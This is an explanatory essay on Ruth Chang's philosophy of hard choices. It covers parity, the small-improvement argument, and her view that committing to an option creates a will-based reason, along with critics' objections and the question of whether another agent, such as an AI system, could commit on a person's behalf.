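# Hard choices, commitment, and whether an AI system may commit on our behalf

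## What makes a choice hard, and what does it mean for two options to be on a par?

Philosophers call a choice hard when it remains unresolved after the person facing it has weighed everything relevant. One option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has worked on such choices since the 1990s. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) describes a single parent offered a dream job in a city where the children would be less happy, and someone who could spend a bonus on a car or give it to Oxfam. Governments also face hard choices between policies, as do judges between plaintiff and defendant.

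Chang makes two claims about these cases. The first, about value, is that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. The second, about the will, is that a person can settle a choice between such options by committing to one of them, and that the commitment creates a reason that did not exist before. Both claims are controversial. Chang (2023), in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, expects them to matter outside philosophy too, and lists government regulation, bioethics and the design of AI systems among their applications.

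Hardness in this sense has little to do with importance. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, allows that choosing a dessert or a toaster oven can be hard. Hardness is also different from the difficulty of carrying out a choice. Someone who must cut off an arm to survive knows what to do but finds it difficult to do.

### Jane's choice and the vocabulary of reasons

Suppose Jane must choose between a career in banking and one in painting. Her case resembles one in Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, where the choice is between becoming an investment banker and becoming a graphic artist, and what matters includes exciting work, financial security and time to raise a family. Jane has talked to bankers and painters, tried both kinds of work and thought hard about the sort of life she wants. Banking would make her secure, while painting would let her do something new. She still cannot honestly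 say that either career would be better for her.

Philosophers use *reason* to mean a fact that counts for or against doing something. The fact that the bank pays well is a reason for Jane to work there, and the fact that its hours are long is a reason not to. The reason is the fact, not Jane's motive, so she can have a reason she has never noticed.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) takes the case of a patient who learns from the doctor that he or she is ten pounds overweight, which is a reason to cut out sugar. On one traditional account, it is a reason because cutting out sugar would be good in some way. On the rival account, it is a reason because cutting out sugar would serve the patient's desire to be healthy. Chang calls both kinds *given reasons*, meaning reasons that a person has whatever he or she wills. The pain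 that an action would cause is a standard example. Reasons based on desires also count as given, even though the desires are the person's own, because a person cannot create a desire just by deciding to have it. Jane can raise her arm by deciding to raise it, but she cannot make herself want the banker's life that way. At most she can do things that might bring the desire about.

Given reasons settle most choices. Where they favour neither option, people often just *pick*, selecting one without any reason to prefer it. A shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup picks, and so does anyone who tosses a coin. Nobody thinks less of the shopper for this, because the tins are equally good. If Jane's two careers were also equally good, her choice would be like the shopper's, and agonising over it would be a waste of time. Chang's test is meant to determine whether the careers are equally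 good.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the bank has offered Jane £80,000 a year. She compares the job with painting and finds neither better. Then the bank raises its offer to £82,000 and changes nothing else. The new offer is plainly better than the old one, but it would be strange if the raise made the job better than painting. A choice between two ways of life does not usually depend on £2,000, and Jane may quite reasonably still find neither option better.

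But if banking and painting had been equally good, the raise should have decided the matter. Two parcels that balance on a pair of scales stop balancing when someone lays a coin on one of them. Jane's careers do not behave like the parcels, so they did not balance in the first place. Set out in steps, after the version in Chang's *Hard Choices*, the argument runs:

1. Banking at £80,000 is neither better nor worse than painting, as a career for Jane.
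2. Banking at £82,000 is better than banking at £80,000, as a career for Jane.
3. Banking at £82,000 is not better than painting, as a career for Jane.
4. If two things are equally good in some respect, either can stand in for the other in any comparison in that respect.
5. So banking at £80,000 and painting are not equally good. (If they were, then by 4 painting could take the place of the £80,000 job in 2, and the £82,000 job would be better than painting, which 3 denies.)
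6. So, as careers for Jane, banking at £80,000 is not better than painting, not worse than it and not equally good.

The argument repeats "as a career for Jane" to keep the basis of comparison fixed. Chang holds that nothing is simply better than anything else, only better in some respect, and she calls the respect that matters in a given choice its *covering consideration*. Without a fixed one, the argument could shift from "better paid" in one line to "better for Jane" in the next. The raise must also be large enough to make the job definitely better than it was. If £2,000 is so little that Jane might misjudge its effect, the bank can offer more.

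Chang named this reasoning, but she traces it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. She notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier as a behavioural test to tell real indifference from preference. She also cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people do make the judgements the premises describe.

Critics dispute premise 1. Someone who thinks that Jane merely lacks knowledge will reply that she is entitled to say only "I cannot tell which career is better". One of the careers may well be better, in which case the premise is false. (If they are exactly equal, premise 3 is false instead.) Someone who thinks that "better" is vague will reply that premise 1 is neither true nor false.

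Chang begins her defence of the premise with a choice between desserts. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. The diner can hardly be missing some fact, since people have the last word on what tastes better to them right now. Chang concedes that few choices are like this, and that choices between careers are not, because they depend on matters about which the chooser can be wrong. For those she relies on what she calls practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes. A commuter who is fairly sure of having switched off the kitchen lights need not go home to check. Jane could likewise be sure enough that neither career is better. Chang describes these grounds as "by no means conclusive".

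### Parity

If the argument works, it shows only that neither of Jane's careers is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Most philosophers and economists would conclude that the careers do not compare at all, because they assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it.

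In her own account, two options are *on a par* when the difference in value between them is greater than zero but favours neither. The difference between lemon sorbet and mud favours the sorbet, and the difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. Sorbet and apple pie differ in how they please, since one is sharp and cold and the other sweet and warm, but the difference favours neither.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Is it greater than zero? |
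|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value to ask about | |

The last row is easy to confuse with the second, but equally good options differ in value by zero, whereas incomparable options have no difference in value of any size, even zero.

According to Chang, we can expect two options to be on a par if they have very different kinds of value but lie in the same "neighbourhood" of value overall. In her example, one student essay is original but poorly developed, another is solid and well written but only repeats what the class covered, and both deserve a B. Chang admits that the notion of a neighbourhood is rough, since one B paper can still be better than another, and that it needs more work before it can be applied mechanically. Jane's careers fit the two conditions well enough, because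 each would give her a good life, but in a very different way.

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but parity does not follow this rule. The £82,000 bank job is on a par with painting, and painting is on a par with the £80,000 bank job. But the £82,000 job is better than the £80,000 job, so those two are not on a par. So no single list from best to worst, even with ties, can hold all three of Jane's options. Numbers cannot represent them in the usual way either, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater.

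Chang thinks this counts against representing value with numbers. To score two very different goods on one scale, someone would have to fix an exchange rate between them. Chang mocks this idea in *Three Dogmas of Normativity* by supposing that the quality of pleasure in a hot tub is 1.246 times that of a bungee jump. Those who think that better, worse and equal are the only relations can answer that the rates are real but imprecise, a strategy Chang finds in Derek Parfit. She replies that whatever rules out exact rates may also rule out the assumption that only three relations exist. But she holds that goods can be compared without a common unit. For example, a lifetime's achievement is better than a slice of pie, even though no unit measures both.

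*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses what Chang calls the chaining argument to argue that two options can be comparable even when none of the three familiar relations holds. Applied to Jane's careers, it would go roughly as follows. A banking job could be so dreary and badly paid that painting is clearly better, which makes the two comparable. A series of small improvements could turn that job into the one Jane has been offered. If no such improvement can make a comparable pair incomparable, then painting and the job she has been offered are comparable too. Luke Elson objects that this resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. He thinks the appearance of parity comes from vagueness in the ordinary comparisons.

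### Other diagnoses

In Chang's strict sense, a hard choice is a choice between options on a par. Philosophers who reject parity agree that Jane faces a difficulty but explain it differently.

One explanation is that Jane's choice is hard because of ignorance. Either one career is better for her or the two are exactly equal, but she does not know which is true. Chang thinks this is perhaps the most widely accepted explanation. If it is right, Jane should keep gathering information for as long as the delay is worth it, and then act on her best estimate.

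*Incomparability.* Joseph Raz, the best-known defender of this view, accepts that none of the three relations holds and concludes that the options cannot be compared. On his view, Jane may rationally take either career, and wanting one is enough to make choosing it rational. Chang doubts that anyone can choose rationally between incomparable options. She thinks Jane could only "plump" for one, an act to which reasons do not apply.

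*Vagueness.* John Broome and others hold that it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than, or equal to the other. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang describes the linguistic form of this view, on which the indeterminacy comes from the phrase "better than" or the concept behind it, much as nothing in the word "bald" fixes how many hairs are too many. As Chang reads the view, if Jane's case is vague in this way, she may rationally resolve it however she likes.

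These diagnoses disagree about what makes Jane's choice hard, and only the first suggests that more information might help. If Chang is right about parity, more information will not help either. One response is a permissive rule that a person may choose any option that is not worse than another. Tenenbaum finds such a rule appealing but asks why, if things are so simple, some of these choices should be hard at all. The rule permits Jane to become either a banker or a painter, but her difficulty was never a lack of permission. Chang thinks Jane can still commit to one of the careers and so give herself a reason to prefer it. This leaves open what a choice can be based on when the given reasons do not settle it, and whether anyone but Jane may make it.

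## How is a commitment supposed to create a reason?

Jane has compared banking with painting and found them on a par. She has plenty of reasons for each career and has weighed them properly, but they don't settle which one she should choose. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang, 2009) describes given reasons that fail in this way as having *run out*. According to hybrid voluntarism, Jane can now create a further reason herself.

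### Jane's commitment

Suppose Jane fixes on the fact that painting would let her do something new, and wills that this fact be a reason for her to paint. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the content of such an act as "Let this be a reason!" Jane need not say the words, and she may not even notice that she has done it. If the act succeeds, the fact becomes a will-based reason for her, and it joins the given reasons she already had. Those reasons favoured neither career. With the new one added, she may have most reason to paint, and if she is rational she will then paint. ("May", because Chang does not claim that a will-based reason always tips the choice.)

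Jane now has a reason to choose painting that she did not have before, and it exists because she willed it. The two careers have not changed, and she has not discovered that painting was better for her all along or that she had given novelty too little weight.

This "because" expresses grounding rather than cause and effect. Philosophers say that one fact *grounds* another when the first makes the second the case. Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, explains the idea with parents who name their baby Winston. Their naming him Winston makes it true that this is his name, without setting off some further process that ends in his having it. Chang adds the will as a third ground of reasons, alongside the two traditional ones, value and desire.

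This seems to count the novelty of painting twice, since Jane already considered it when she compared the careers. Chang replies that one fact can be a reason twice over, much as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object. The novelty of painting gives Jane one reason because novelty is worth having (or because she wants it), and another because she has committed to it.

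She could also commit to a fact that previously had no bearing on the choice. In Chang's 2009 paper, a person torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist might make a reason out of a cousin's whim, the secret pleasure of wearing sequins, or the profits of Korean rope manufacturers. But it must be a fact that could count in favour of the option. In normal circumstances, the fact that someone is wearing red shoes cannot count in favour of giving away a kidney, and Chang does not think willing can change this.

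Jane wills a reason for painting rather than painting itself. Raz also gives the will a role when reasons run out, but in his example a person choosing between a banana and a pear wills to have the banana, and so takes it. Chang objects that this may explain how the person comes to take the banana but doesn't give them any more reason to take it. Willing an option also doesn't always strengthen the case for it. Someone forced to either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain might will the stranger's pain, which could make causing it worse.

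Chang often compares commitment to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for good philosophy papers can stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", and from then on it does, at least for the teacher. But someone who breaks her own stipulation makes a mistake only by rules that she may have no reason to follow. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, holds that a person who ignores a will-based reason makes a worse mistake, because she fails to respond to a real reason. This is supposed to be because, in committing, Jane puts her very agency behind the fact's being a reason. Chang deliberately leaves "willing" undefined, hoping to capture a notion that people already have, so much of the view depends on an act that readers must recognise from their own lives.

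### Deciding, wanting, promising and drifting

People use the word "commitment" in many senses, and Chang arrives at hers by elimination. Her main example is someone who has been seeing a man, Harry, on and off for years and wonders whether to commit to him. She thinks an account of commitment has to allow for four things. A person can decide to commit. A commitment can begin at a particular moment and last for years. It can be optional, in that committing and not committing may be equally rational. And it explains why a committed partner has reasons that a casual one lacks, such as a reason to give Harry a kidney.

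A commitment is not a desire, since desires do not come at will. Commitments can also survive without the matching desires. A wife who no longer wants to be with her husband may still be committed to him, and a man who hates exercise may be committed to his morning exercises. Nor is a commitment a belief. Two people with the same evidence about their relationships can differ in whether they commit without either being irrational, but they can hardly differ that way in what they believe.

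A promise needs someone to receive it, but a commitment in Chang's sense does not. If Jane promises her father that she will paint, he can hold her to it even if she has never committed to painting. Someone alone in a living room, by contrast, can commit to Brad Pitt. Chang's best illustration is the stock romantic film in which a carefree bachelor sees, just before the heroine boards her plane, that she is the one. He makes this commitment by himself, and the wedding vows come later. Without the commitment, the vows would bind him just as much but would be hollow.

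A commitment is easier to confuse with a decision, since Jane would probably make both on the same day. But a decision creates no reason to carry it out. Intending to cut off his thumb at noon gives a person no more reason to do it, though he would be inconsistent if he kept the intention and did not act on it. Likewise, Jane could decide to paint, and write to the bank to refuse its offer, without making anything a reason.

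The idea closest to commitment is the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of a self-governing policy, a standing plan to treat certain desires as giving one reasons when one deliberates. Jane might adopt a policy of treating her taste for novelty this way. Chang argues that such a policy faces a dilemma. If the facts Jane treats as reasons are not reasons, she is knowingly giving them a weight they lack. If they are already reasons, the policy cannot have made them reasons. Chang thinks that treating something *as if* it were a reason always involves some pretence, and that commitment involves none.

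Jane might also do none of these things. Suppose she comes from a family of bankers, the bank's deadline arrives first, and she starts work there because that is what happens next. She has then drifted into banking. Chang mentions drifting only in passing, with the example of a person from a long line of lawyers who ends up practising law. A drifter has not engaged her will in making something about the career a reason. The lack of a decision is not enough to make someone a drifter, since a person can be committed to a career without ever having decided on it, even unconsciously. Drifting need not be irrational, since Jane's given reasons allow her to take either job. But unless something else has changed, she has no more reason to be a banker than to be a painter, even after years at the bank.

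A drifter and a committed banker might look the same from the outside, because a commitment requires no witness and no particular behaviour. According to Chang, the sign of a commitment is how facts seem to the person who made it. For example, if Harry is in hospital, heavily sedated, and his bedpan is full, someone who is merely dating him sees this as a matter for the nurses, while someone who has committed to him may see it as an urgent reason to empty the bedpan.

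### What a commitment cannot do

If people could create reasons at will, they could presumably justify anything. Hybrid voluntarism therefore gives priority to given reasons. These determine whether a person can create a will-based reason at all, and when they favour one option, no will-based reason can give the person more reason to choose the other.

Chang describes two conditions under which a person can create such a reason. One is parity, which is Jane's situation. (The formal condition also covers incomparable options, but Chang believes that only parity leaves room for a successful commitment.) Two identical tins of soup do not qualify, because the reasons for them are exactly equal. The other condition is that the given reasons favour one option, but there is no fact about exactly how much.

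Chang illustrates the second condition with an oncologist who is close to developing a vaccine against cancer. Harry needs a kidney, but the anaesthetic for donating one would dull the creativity the doctor's work requires. The doctor has more given reason to keep the kidney, though nothing fixes how much more. If the doctor commits to Harry, Harry's need becomes a will-based reason to donate. This narrows the gap between the two sides, but the doctor still has most reason to keep the kidney.

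Chang's conditions for creating a will-based reason have changed between papers. In 2009 a person could create one only where the given reasons did not pick out one option, which would rule out the oncologist's will-based reason. *Do We Have Normative Powers?* requires only that the reasons at stake cannot be measured on a scale with units. If all that matters is the number of lives saved, saving five people beats saving one by exactly four, and a person cannot create a reason by committing. Moral goodness has no such scale, so when it is what matters, a person can commit even though the reasons to save five are stronger. Since few choices involve goods that can be measured in units, Chang concludes that people can commit "pretty much all the time".

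Suppose Jane has committed to painting and the bank then makes its £82,000 offer. Under the rule about priority, her commitment can still settle the matter, because the job is still on a par with painting. But if the bank offered so much that banking became the better career for her, she would have most reason to take the job despite her commitment.

Jane can also take her commitment back by willing it away, and Chang accepts this as part of the nature of commitments. A couple who grow apart may go on willing each other's interests to be reasons despite the temptation to stop, or they may stop, which people sometimes call falling out of love. This might make commitments seem too easy to leave. Chang answers that the person's original reasons for committing may still be there, and that a commitment usually has effects on other people that remain after it is withdrawn. Without such effects,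 a commitment is easy to leave, as when a teenager commits to Harry Potter or Prince Harry and drops him the same day.

These effects are separate from the commitment itself. After committing to painting, Jane might rent a studio and promise a gallery six pictures, and her partner might turn down a job in another city so that she can stay near the studio. She then has new reasons to paint, but they are given reasons, explained by ordinary principles about promises and other people's reliance, just as a principle explains why someone who punches a stranger has a reason to make amends. They could have arisen without any commitment, if Jane had drifted into painting and the gallery had relied on her anyway. And if Jane withdraws her commitment, her will-based reason disappears at once, but she still owes the gallery its pictures. Such reasons can become very strong. Chang thinks that a committed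 partner who has led Harry to count on a kidney could act wrongly by refusing to donate it, even though the commitment was optional.

### A reason for one person

A will-based reason is a reason only for the person who creates it. If Jane commits to the novelty of painting, that novelty becomes a will-based reason for her to paint. Her sister, facing the same choice, gets no reason from Jane's commitment and would have to make her own. More importantly, her sister cannot make the commitment for Jane. She can advise Jane, pay for the canvases, or promise to support her, which may change Jane's given reasons, but she cannot create a will-based reason for Jane. Chang puts the point in terms of stipulation: a person who gives a new word a meaning does so only for herself. Other people may adopt the word later, but the meaning they then share no longer rests on her stipulation.

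Chang also has an argument for this. Suppose you could will, on my behalf, that Harry's need is not a reason for me to give him my kidney, while I could will that it is. If both acts worked, the same fact would both be and not be a reason for me, which is impossible. The argument shows that two people cannot both have full power over one person's reasons, but it does not by itself show that the power must belong to that person. That further step relies on the idea that committing means putting one's own agency behind a fact, and nobody else can put Jane's agency behind a fact for her.

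According to Chang, a private reason in this sense is still objective. Once Jane has committed, anyone who denies that she has the reason is wrong. Others may still think it was silly or imprudent of her to create it, and Chang allows such judgements as reports of how things look from the critic's standpoint. But Chang denies that Jane can have made a mistake about her reasons in committing as she did, because nothing guides a person in willing one fact rather than another to be a reason. In a footnote, Chang suggests that courts and other government-like institutions can also create will-based reasons when their given reasons run out, so "one person" may be too narrow.

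The idea that the will can be a source of reasons comes from Kant, but Chang's version is much more modest. As Chang reads Kant, and as Christine Korsgaard has more recently developed his idea, all practical reasons come from the will, and what a rational will wills is not optional. Kant holds that the moral law binds the will, and Korsgaard argues that such requirements are part of what it is to act at all. Chang holds that only some reasons come from the will, and that people are free to will them or not within the limits set by given reasons. She denies that Kantians believe in created reasons, because on their view nobody controls what the will must will, though she acknowledges that this reading is controversial. She also distinguishes her view from that of the existentialists, who are usually interpreted as believing that there are no reasons before a person chooses.

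### Chang's arguments

In most of her arguments, Chang points to a familiar feature of choosing or caring, argues that given reasons alone cannot explain it, and offers will-based reasons as the explanation. Each argument therefore depends on whether she describes that feature correctly and whether the other explanations fail, and her critics dispute both.

The 2009 paper begins with a puzzle about deliberation. The person choosing between philosophy and the trapeze has investigated both careers, imagined both lives, taken advice, and become practically certain that the reasons have run out. Going over the reasons again should be pointless, yet it seems sensible to keep thinking in the hope of reaching a conclusion about which career to choose. Someone in the same position with two dinners, say chicken pot pie and roasted squab, should just pick one. Chang denies that the greater importance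 of careers explains the difference. If the reasons have run out in the same way in both cases, the importance of the choice does not change that, and it cannot explain why more thinking might produce an answer.

Her solution is to divide deliberation into two stages. In the first, people weigh the reasons they have been given. In the second, they work out which facts to make into reasons. When Jane lies awake over security and novelty for the tenth time, she has moved on from weighing them to considering which one to commit to. People choosing dinner seldom need the second stage because the choice has little to do with who they are, although a world-class chef might.

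This explains the agonising well if the agonising is reasonable. But it could instead be the understandable anxiety of a person about to rule out a way of life, and explaining that requires no new kind of reason. It is also somewhat hard to call the second stage deliberation, because Chang holds that reasons do not guide a person in willing one fact rather than another to be a reason.

In the same paper, Chang asks how people can shape who they are while always following their reasons. She imagines that she and an exact double start with the same given reasons. She ends up with most reason to spend her free time train-spotting, and the double with most reason to collect stamps. In a more serious version, each is poor and has one child, and each has sufficient reason either to keep him or to give him up to a loving, wealthy family. One makes the child's importance to her a reason to keep him,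 and she keeps him. The other makes the wonderful life he would have a reason to give him up, and she gives him up. Both act rationally, and each has most reason to do what she does.

A person's *rational identity*, in Chang's terms, is the set of reasons that settle what she ought to do across all the choices she might face. It need not match her self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as shy may have most reason to spend the evening at karaoke. It is hard to see how a person could make her own rational identity. When given reasons favour one option, a rational person follows them. When they don't, she can pick, but picking an option gives her no more reason to choose it. Her pick may affect what she has reason to do later, but only in the way that a coin toss might. If she could instead create a reason for one option, she would have more reason to choose it and would help make her own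 rational identity.

An opponent can reply that rational identities grow, "like our toenails", out of people's inborn desires and surroundings, and that people do not make them at all. Chang admits that something like this may be true at a deeper level of explanation, and answers it mainly by appealing to the conviction that people help shape who they are. The example of the doubles does not settle the issue either, because anyone who believes only in given reasons will say that two people with the same given reasons have most reason to do the same things, or are equally free to do either.

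Chang's argument from relationships begins with Harry, who is $50 short of a theatre ticket. If he is the barista who makes your coffee each morning, you may have reason to tip him well and ask about his pet, but not to buy his ticket or give him a kidney. If you are committed to him, you may have reason to buy the ticket and even to give the kidney. The usual explanation is that some principle gives you these reasons when you are committed to someone, just as another gives you a reason to make amends when you punch someone on the nose, so the commitment triggers the reasons but does not create them.

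Chang thinks the usual explanation cannot work if committing is willing something to be a reason. A person who wills this assumes that willing can create the reason. On the usual explanation it cannot, so under its principle people would gain a reason by acting on a false assumption. A clear-sighted and fully rational person could not act on that assumption, and so could not commit to anyone. Chang finds it more plausible that willing does create the reason.

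The argument's weak point is its "if", the assumption that the will can create reasons. Philosophers who think of commitment as a mixture of feelings, beliefs and habits avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on that assumption. Samuel Scheffler, for example, traces the special reasons we have in relationships to the value of those relationships, which depends partly on how the people in them value each other. Chang thinks he is probably right about uncommitted relationships and about some of the reasons in committed ones. She disagrees about the other reasons in committed relationships, and hypothesizes that they arise in a different way.

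Jane first appears in *Grounding practical normativity*, in an argument against philosophers who hold that all reasons depend on facts independent of us. Suppose Jane reasonably believes that she has most reason to paint, but in fact she has most reason to work on Wall Street. If she asks why, these philosophers must sooner or later answer that this is just how things are. That answer is good enough when someone asks why a drowning stranger's life outweighs a pair of new shoes, but much less satisfying when she asks how to spend her life. General principles do not help much either, since "Help people unless the cost is too high" leaves open whether losing a leg is too high a cost. Chang thinks that will-based reasons can supply the missing explanation. In that paper, though, a hard case is any important and unclear case on which reasonable people differ, which includes more than choices between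 options on a par. Chang also calls her case against these philosophers an outline, and says she does not aim to prove that the hybrid view is true.

A later argument concerns how people come to face one choice rather than another. Someone on a sofa, wondering whether to read on or make coffee, could instead be wondering whether to give money to Oxfam or fly out to help after a disaster. If values such as autonomy and well-being permit the person to face any of several choices, a philosopher who believes only in given reasons can say that the person had sufficient reason to face any of them and just happened to face this one. Chang finds this unsatisfying and thinks the power to create reasons offers a better answer.

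In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang turns to normative powers in general, of which the standard examples are promising, consenting and forgiving. If you promise to wash my car, you seem to give yourself a reason to wash it. Such powers interest Chang because they would make some of our reasons "up to us", unlike the reason to swerve when a boulder falls on the road. She considers four explanations of how they might do this.

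Social rules are the first possible explanation, but a rule creates reasons only if something justifies it. Thieves' rule against informing on each other, for example, gives nobody a real reason to keep quiet. Normative principles do create reasons, but on this explanation a promise produces a reason the same way a punch or a boulder does, by satisfying the condition of a principle that already held. The freedom to promise is then only the ordinary freedom to act, like the freedom to punch.

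David Owens appeals instead to human interests, including an interest in having the right to oblige others. Chang points out that people also have an interest in outdoing their neighbours, but that this gives them no power to bind themselves by reasons that would frustrate their neighbours' plans. Only interests that are part of a good life can explain such a power, so the explanation depends on values. Seana Shiffrin gives the most rigorous argument of this kind, that morally valuable relationships would be impossible without the power to promise. Chang is unsure, and recalls the philosopher James Griffin saying that he had not made a promise since he was twelve and made arrangements with people instead. Raz holds that we have normative powers when it is good, all things considered, for us to have them. But then we could not tell whether a power exists without knowing how people will use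 it, and abuse might be common enough that no power passed the test. Chang argues that even if one of these accounts showed that we have such powers, it would not show how they make our reasons up to us.

Chang tentatively concludes that the explanation must instead lie in the will, which she takes to ground some reasons. Much depends on what she requires of a normative power, and she admits that the term's meaning is largely a matter of stipulation. T. M. Scanlon explains promising by a principle of fidelity and sees no need for a special power. Chang's argument gives him little reason to change his mind unless he already believes that people have the kind of freedom over their reasons that she wants to explain.

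## Does committing create a reason, or does it only seem to?

Suppose that late one evening Jane commits to painting. She tells nobody, signs nothing, and has not yet turned the bank down. If Chang is right, Jane wakes the next morning with a reason to paint that she did not have the day before. She has not had time to make promises or spend money, so neither can explain the new reason. Few real commitments are this bare, but the example is useful for testing the objections because only Jane's will has changed overnight.

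### Bootstrapping

Philosophers speak of *bootstrapping* when someone seems to get a justification out of nothing. The usual example is trying to justify a foolish plan just by adopting it. Chang denies that intentions create reasons, which raises the question of why willing should create them.

Part of the answer is that Jane's case differs from the fool's. The fool starts with an unjustified plan and claims to end with a justified one, whereas Jane was already justified in painting before she committed. She also could not have justified a career that was worse for her by committing to it, because given reasons take priority. In the written discussion at a 2020 symposium on normative powers, the philosopher Brad Hooker applied Chang's view to a choice between saving one person and saving a million. He found it hard to believe that anyone has the power to create reasons in that case. Chang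 replied that someone could create a reason to save the one, who might be their own child, but would still have most reason to save the million.

Jane's commitment does change the status of the bank job, the option she gives up. Before committing, she could have taken it without making a mistake. If her new reason tips the balance, taking it would now be a mistake, at least while the commitment lasts. So a milder form of the worry remains. Her commitment has not made an unreasonable choice reasonable, but a critic will still want to know how she has apparently made the bank job unreasonable just by willing.

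Chang answers that the willing grounds the reason, with no further ground behind it. Critics may feel that this is no answer, since an act of will is only an event in Jane's life, and events normally need some principle or value to make them matter. In discussion with Chang, Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher and the symposium's other speaker, pointed out that reasons cannot rest on further reasons and values for ever. This point helps Chang, although he did not offer it for that purpose. Tadros thinks that his reason not to harm an animal may rest on the badness of the harm, but that his reason not to walk over a grave rests on no further value. Some reasons, then, must rest either on nothing or on facts that do not concern what is good or what anyone ought to do.

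This entitles Chang to stop explaining at some point, but it does not show that the will is the right place to stop. She calls the willing *reflexive*, meaning that Jane wills novelty to be a reason through that very act of willing. But people can also will an arm to move through that very act of willing, and Chang acknowledges that reflexivity belongs to what a person wills and does not explain how willing can create a reason. She ultimately asks readers to accept that willing is one of the things that make facts into reasons. A philosopher who holds that pain simply is a reason not to cause it asks for something similar, but nearly everyone already believes that about pain.

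### Wicked and silly commitments

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines a nastier Jane. As a banker, she could disappoint poor people who apply for loans, and she wills this fact to be a reason for her to take the job. Banking is a permissible career and is on a par with painting, so the priority of given reasons does not rule this out. If this new reason tips the balance, Jane has most reason to become a banker because the job would let her disappoint poor people.

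The priority rule does better with wicked actions. Someone who wills a reason to betray a friend will still have most reason not to, assuming given reasons always oppose immoral acts. Chang has suggested that a reason that can never change the result is hardly different from no reason. Schaab points out that such a reason can still narrow the gap between the decent option and the wicked one, and he doubts that everyone will find this harmless.

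A similar problem arises for the view that reasons come from desires. Derek Parfit imagined a person who wants to suffer future agony for its own sake, still wants it after ideal deliberation, and has no other desire that the agony would frustrate. If all reasons came from desires, this person would have a decisive reason to bring the agony about. Parfit concluded that no desire ever gives anyone a reason. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, accepts that the example counts against the view that every reason comes from desire. People who hold that view cannot exclude a desire on the basis of its content, since on their theory content should make no difference. But Behrends thinks Parfit's conclusion goes too far. If only some reasons come from desires, the others can count against the agony, and the desire for it need not be decisive.

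Chang's priority rule has the same structure, with acts of will in place of desires. Behrends notes that his argument lends no special support to her version. He defends the general idea that reasons have more than one source, and someone could accept it while denying that the will is one of them. Davia's view in *A Defense of Hybrid Voluntarism* is closer to Chang's. He argues that some facts are reasons because of normative facts that do not depend on anyone's mind, and others because of acts of will. His view leaves out desire, which Chang accepts as a possible ground of given reasons.

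A rule about which reasons win does not help with Schaab's Jane, because banking is no worse than painting. To exclude her reason, Chang would need a limit on which facts can become reasons. She has one, which she calls logical, that stops red shoes from becoming a reason to donate a kidney. Schaab doubts that this limit comes from logic. He suspects that people reject the shoes because they already have opinions about what counts in favour of donating a kidney, and those opinions should be irrelevant to what a person can create by will. Excluding Jane's cruel reason would raise the same difficulty. If the misery of loan applicants cannot become a reason because it was not one before, then the trapeze artist's secret pleasure in sequins should not have qualified either.

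Chang would probably do better to accept that Jane has the reason and condemn her for creating it. We can blame someone for giving a colleague a cruel nickname without denying that the nickname exists. But a nickname does not justify anything, whereas Jane's reason is supposed to help justify her choice of career. Hybrid voluntarism would then be consistent, but it would imply that cruelty can help justify a choice, and anyone who thinks cruelty can never do that has a serious objection to the view.

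Silly commitments are less of a problem for Chang's view. If Jane makes the bank's handsome staircase her reason for working there, a trivial fact decides how she will spend her life. But both careers were good, and a coin toss would have been an even more trivial basis for choosing. Chang allows that Jane's friends can still tell her she was silly to commit to a staircase.

### Can Jane act against her own commitment?

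Schaab's main objection rests on the idea that a reason must be something a person can fail to act on. The failure need not be likely, or even psychologically possible, but it must be conceivable. Suppose that in the morning Jane thinks about her rent, loses her nerve and accepts the bank's offer. Chang will want to say that Jane has acted against her reason to paint. But that reason lasts only as long as Jane wills it, and by choosing the bank she may have stopped willing it. If so, she no longer had the reason when she chose, and she did not fail to act on it. If the same thing happens whenever people act against their commitments, nobody can ever violate one. A commitment would then make banking psychologically harder to choose without giving Jane any reason against it.

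Chang could point to a commitment's effects on other people, who may have relied on it. Jane's commitment has not affected anyone yet, and Schaab thinks such effects would not help Chang's case even if it had. They would show that Jane could be at fault for letting down her gallery, but not that she could be at fault simply because she committed.

Chang could also appeal to her distinction between committing and deciding. If these are separate acts, Jane might decide on the bank while still willing novelty to be a reason to paint. Schaab grants the distinction, but he is less sure that a person can decide *against* an option while still willing a reason for it. Even if that is possible, he thinks Chang has not explained what distinguishes the two acts.

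In 2020 Chang answered a different question that bears on this one. Someone alone on a desert island names a ball Winston and that evening calls it Blinston. Chang thinks this is in some sense a mistake, unless the person has withdrawn the name Winston in the meantime.

The same distinction seems to apply to Jane. If the novelty of painting matters no more to her when she signs the bank's contract than it did before she committed, she has withdrawn her commitment. But if novelty still seems to her to give her most reason to paint, and she signs because she is frightened, her commitment is intact and she is failing to live up to it. People often act against what they think they have most reason to do, and it is hard to see why reasons they have created should be an exception. So Schaab has not shown that failure is impossible on Chang's view.

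His objection is stronger as a complaint that the failure amounts to little, since Jane can avoid it by withdrawing her commitment a moment before she signs. The comparison with naming does not help Chang much either, because she admits that people who break their own stipulations may have had no reason to follow them. She needs to show that will-based reasons have more authority than names, and the desert island example does not show this.

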